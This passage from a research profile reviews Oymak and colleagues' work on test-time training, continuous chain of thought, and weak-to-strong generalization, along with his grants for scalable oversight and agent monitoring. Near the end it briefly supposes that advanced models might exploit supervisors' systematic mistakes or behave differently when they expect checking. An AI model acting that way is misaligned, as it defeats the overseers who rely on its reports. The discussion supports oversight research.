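where 1 is the error of always predicting zero. The gain is largest when the context is short. Gozeten and colleagues compared this with taking the step from a model whose weights are all zero. For n = 200 and d = 400, their formulas give these errors:

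| Labelled examples k | Pretrained start | Zero start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| 800 | 0.47 | 0.35 |

The zero start becomes better at about k = 360. One gradient step can change W only by a rank-1 matrix. That is enough to learn a single task from zero, but not to remove everything in the pretrained weights that is irrelevant to it. If the new task lies entirely outside the directions covered in pretraining, the zero start is always better.

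A transformer with the GPT-2 architecture, trained on synthetic regression, had a similar crossover. The more practical test used TabPFN v2, a pretrained transformer that classifies rows of a table by in-context learning. After test-time training, it was almost as accurate with 200 examples in its context as the original model was with 1,000.

Gozeten and colleagues describe this as a fivefold reduction in the examples required. But the adjustment used 1,000 labelled examples, so the method reduces computation rather than the number of labels needed. This is still useful, because the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the context length and would fall about 25-fold. The procedure also ran 50 training iterations on each group of examples, far more than the single step in the theorem. Of Oymak's experiments described here, this one comes closest to a model in practical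 use.

### Reasoning with continuous tokens

Language models often solve hard problems by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. The model picks one token at each step, which commits it to one line of reasoning. In *Continuous Chain of Thought Enables Parallel Exploration and Reasoning*, Gozeten, Ildiz and colleagues (2026) instead let the model pass a weighted mixture of tokens to the next step, so it can follow several lines at once.

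The subset-sum problem, finding numbers in a list that add up to a target, shows the possible benefit. Ten numbers have 1,024 subsets, and an ordinary chain of thought builds one at a time. A mixed token can hold all the partial sums if its vector has enough dimensions to keep them apart. Gozeten and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can solve the problem this way. Their proof constructs suitable weights but does not show that training would find them.

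Their training method uses several correct solutions for each problem. If three out of four solutions have a 7 at some step and the fourth has a 4, the model learns to output a mixture of 75% 7 and 25% 4. Reinforcement learning needs to try different answers, so they also developed ways to sample such mixtures at random. In experiments on logical reasoning tasks, reinforcement learning improved the models beyond what they had learned from the example solutions. These were small models trained for the purpose, so it is unclear whether the method would help a large language model that has already learned to reason in words.

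Another group independently reached a similar conclusion. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) proves that a two-layer transformer with continuous thoughts can decide whether one point in a network is reachable from another. The transformer needs at most as many steps as the network's diameter, the longest distance between two of its points. The best known method for ordinary chains of thought takes on the order of n² steps for n points, though a faster one hasn't been ruled out. For a network of 100 points with a diameter of 10, that is at most 10 steps compared with roughly 10,000. In the experiments, the two-layer model also outperformed a 12-layer model that used ordinary tokens.

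According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), however, ordinary chains of thought keep an advantage over continuous tokens in approximate counting and sampling, because they choose their tokens at random.

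## Grants and results that bear on AI safety

Since 2024 Oymak has had two grants for research on overseeing AI systems. One of his papers from the same period studies whether a strong model can learn well from a weak supervisor, a problem that safety researchers had posed.

### The grants

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $100,000 for Oymak's work on scalable oversight, ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check. Open Philanthropy's *University of Michigan Scalable Oversight Research* lists the grant under the focus area of potential risks from advanced AI, as one of three grants. The other two were also for $100,000 each. *University of Wisconsin Madison Scalable Oversight Research* names Dimitris Papailiopoulos, and *Princeton University Scalable Oversight Research* names Jason Lee. Papailiopoulos has written at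 least four conference papers with Oymak since 2015.

Oymak's CV also lists a $50,000 share of an OpenAI grant, "Monitoring and Oversight of Language Model Agents". OpenAI's *Research into Agentic AI Systems* (2023) offered $10,000 to $100,000 for projects of three to eight months on the effects and safety of agents, systems that pursue complex goals with little direct supervision. OpenAI planned to notify the winners in February 2024. Oymak's August 2025 CV still lists the contract as under negotiation by the university, but this is probably out of date. He and his students credited "an OpenAI Agentic AI Systems grant" in a paper posted in October 2024, and Gozeten and colleagues also acknowledged OpenAI's support in their 2025 paper on test-time training. The grant therefore very likely went ahead, though no contract or payment record was found to confirm it.

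It is harder to tell what the two grants produced. Both of those papers also acknowledge funding from Open Philanthropy, as does *Selective Attention* (2024), which is about controlling how sharply attention focuses on relevant tokens. But each paper lists several funders without specifying what each one funded. Only the October 2024 paper, on weak-to-strong generalization, has a subject close to oversight. The CV lists no paper on monitoring agents, the stated topic of the OpenAI grant. Together the two grants make up just under 5% of the funding shares Oymak reports.

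A third grant, from Coefficient Giving, is for "Understanding Phase Transitions in Transformer Training Dynamics". Oymak shares it with Wei Hu, an assistant professor of computer science at Michigan. The only source found is a copy of the home page of Oymak's lab, *Statistics & Optimization for Trustworthy AI*, which gives no amount or date, but the grant's place in the news list suggests 2026. The phase transitions are presumably sudden drops in a model's error after a long flat period in training, unlike those in Oymak's doctoral work. Hu, who is on leave at OpenAI, has two papers on such abrupt learning in transformers. One uses matrix completion (filling in the missing entries of a matrix), which is close to the subject of Oymak's thesis.

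Open Philanthropy, the funder, also ran a call for technical research on topics it expected to improve "our understanding and control of AI", with about $40 million to spend over five months. Training dynamics could fit that description, but no source found for this report connects the grant to the call.

### Why weak supervision matters for safety

Developers train AI assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, which works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a future model that writes a million lines of complicated code. Human reviewers could not reliably judge whether the code was safe to run, or whether the model was answering questions about it honestly.

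Burns and colleagues, a team at OpenAI, studied this problem by letting a weak model stand in for the human supervisor. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They also trained the large model on correct labels to see how well it could do, and called this result the ceiling. Their measure of success is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

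(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

Weak-to-strong generalization means that a student does better than its teacher. If the teacher is 60% accurate, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that copied its teacher, mistakes included, would recover none of it.

One reason to expect this from language models is that a large pretrained model may already be able to do the task, in which case the weak labels only need to bring out what it knows. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. It recovered nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues added a loss term that encouraged confident predictions. The results were much poorer for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to how developers align their models.

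Burns and colleagues also gave two reasons why the real problem could be harder than their version. GPT-4's training text already included many examples of human work at the level they were trying to elicit, but superhuman models may have no such examples. Future models may also be very good at predicting human judgments, including mistaken ones, which would make imitating a supervisor easier than doing the task properly.

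### A regression model of weak teachers

Knowledge distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2024) analysed a version of this problem simple enough for exact formulas. Oymak supervised the work with Marco Mondelli of the Institute of Science and Technology Austria.

Each example has p features with Gaussian values, and its true label is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The student is an overparameterized linear model, trained on n examples with n < p. It uses the coefficients with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit the training labels exactly, as gradient descent from zero would. The teacher is another linear model whose predictions replace the true labels. The goal is to find the teacher that gives the student the lowest error on new data.

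Other teachers can work better than the true coefficients because the student is biased toward small coefficients and learns only part of each one. For a feature with variance λ, it learns a fraction of about λ/(λ + τ), where τ is the number that makes these fractions add up to n over all the features. The student therefore learns high-variance features almost completely and low-variance features hardly at all. The unlearned part acts like extra noise in the labels and disturbs the student's other estimates.

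The best teacher compensates for this by enlarging the coefficients of high-variance features, because the student will shrink them, and reducing those of low-variance features. It switches from enlarging to reducing where the fraction learned equals Ω, the sum of the squared fractions divided by n.

A simpler teacher uses the true coefficients for some features and ignores the rest. Ildiz and colleagues call this teacher weak because it has fewer features than the student. If ζ is the fraction of a coefficient that the student fails to learn, the best such teacher ignores exactly the features for which ζ² is above 1 − Ω.

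Suppose there are 100 features with variance 81 and 100 with variance 1. All the true coefficients are 1, the labels have no noise and the student trains on 100 examples. Then τ is 9, so the student learns 90% of each high-variance coefficient and 10% of each low-variance one. Ω is 0.82, which makes the threshold 1 − Ω equal to 0.18. ζ² is 0.01 for the high-variance features, which is below the threshold, and 0.81 for the low-variance ones, which is above it, so the best weak teacher leaves out all the low-variance features.

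With true labels, the parts the student does not learn contribute squared errors of 100 × 81 × 0.01 = 81 from the high-variance features and 100 × 1 × 0.81 = 81 from the low-variance features. The disturbance they cause multiplies both by 1/(1 − Ω), or about 5.6, for a total squared error of 900. With the weak teacher, the high-variance features still contribute 450. The student now learns nothing useful about the low-variance features, which adds 100, but they no longer disturb the rest, so the total is 550.

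| Source of the labels | Teacher's own error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| True coefficients | 0 | 900 |
| Weak teacher, high-variance features only | 100 | 550 |
| Best linear teacher | 117 | 531 |

Always predicting zero would give an error of 8,200. The best linear teacher raises the high-variance coefficients by about 5% and cuts the low-variance ones to less than 3% of their true value, but it is only slightly better than the teacher that ignores the low-variance coefficients.

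So training on weak labels can work better than training on the same number of true labels. The advantage disappears if all the features have the same variance, or if there are more examples than features, in which case no teacher works better than the true coefficients.

The table also shows a large difference from OpenAI's experiments. The student trained by the weak teacher has a lower error than one trained on true labels, but its error is 5.5 times its teacher's. In this part of the theory, the student can never outperform its teacher, because its error includes everything the teacher leaves out plus whatever the student itself fails to learn. The teacher is "weak" only in the number of features it uses. Its coefficients for those features are exact, as if it had learned from unlimited data. Ildiz and colleagues also give a formula for a teacher trained on limited data, which matched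 their simulations with 100 features. In that case the student can outperform its teacher, because it shrinks the teacher's random errors along with everything else.

### More data

The second main result is that even the best teacher does not change the rate at which the student's error falls with more data. This holds when the features' variances and contributions to the label both fall as powers of the features' rank.

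In one such case, which Ildiz and colleagues also simulated, the i-th feature has variance 1/i² and contributes 1/i^1.5 to the variance of the label. Whether a student learns from true labels or from the best teacher, its error then falls in proportion to 1/√n, so it needs four times as many examples to halve its error. With unlimited features and no noise, their formulas imply that a student of the best teacher has about 38% less error than one trained on true labels at any large sample size, which is equivalent to having 2.6 times as many true labels.

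### The test on neural networks

Ildiz and colleagues then tested real networks on CIFAR-10 photographs. The student was ResNet-50, a pretrained image-recognition network, and the teachers were three much simpler networks of different sizes, each with three layers. The student beat its teacher in all three cases but never did as well as the same network trained on true labels.

This is the usual pattern in OpenAI's experiments and the reverse of the example above, where the student beat training on true labels but lost to its teacher. Ildiz and colleagues suggest that the small networks did not select features the way the theory requires. That may be right, but a simpler explanation is that the teachers' labels contained too many mistakes, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two because the three teachers differed only in size. The experiment supports weak-to-strong generalization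 in general but gives little support to the theorem about beating true labels.

### What a linear model can show

The regression results show that more accurate labels are not always better for an overparameterized student, and that a student can fit its teacher's labels exactly and still gain from them. Other theorists had explained weak-to-strong generalization by the student's failure to fit its teacher's mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) is closer to that view. It finds that the main limits in classification come from the weak model and the training objective, and it advises against training the student so long that it overfits the weak labels. It also proves that in regression, under certain assumptions, the student's error is lower than its teacher's by at least the amount of their disagreement. For oversight, comparing the student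 with its teacher is more relevant than comparing weak labels with true ones, because people supervising a superhuman model would have no true labels.

The main reason for hope in OpenAI's experiments is that the student has already learned a lot before it sees any weak labels. The linear model leaves this out, since its student starts from zero and learns everything from its n examples. Its teacher's mistakes are also unusually harmless. Human supervisors may make systematic mistakes, such as preferring persuasive answers to correct ones, and a capable model could learn to exploit them. Linear regression also can't represent a student that behaves differently when it predicts that its answers will be checked.

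Average error is also a poor measure of safety. The rule for ignoring features depends on their variance and the number of examples, not on their coefficients. Suppose a sign of malicious code appears in one program out of 10,000. Its variance would be about 0.0001, so under the rule the teacher would probably ignore it, however much damage the malicious programs could do. The theory helps explain when imperfect labels are useful, but a developer cannot use it to determine whether weak supervision of an advanced model would be safe.

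### Public statements

The sources consulted contain no statement by Oymak on AI risk or governance. The talks and courses in his CV have technical titles. His old Riverside page lists "trustworthy and efficient language models" and "LLMs as interactive agents" among his research topics, but he doesn't say there what he means by "trustworthy".
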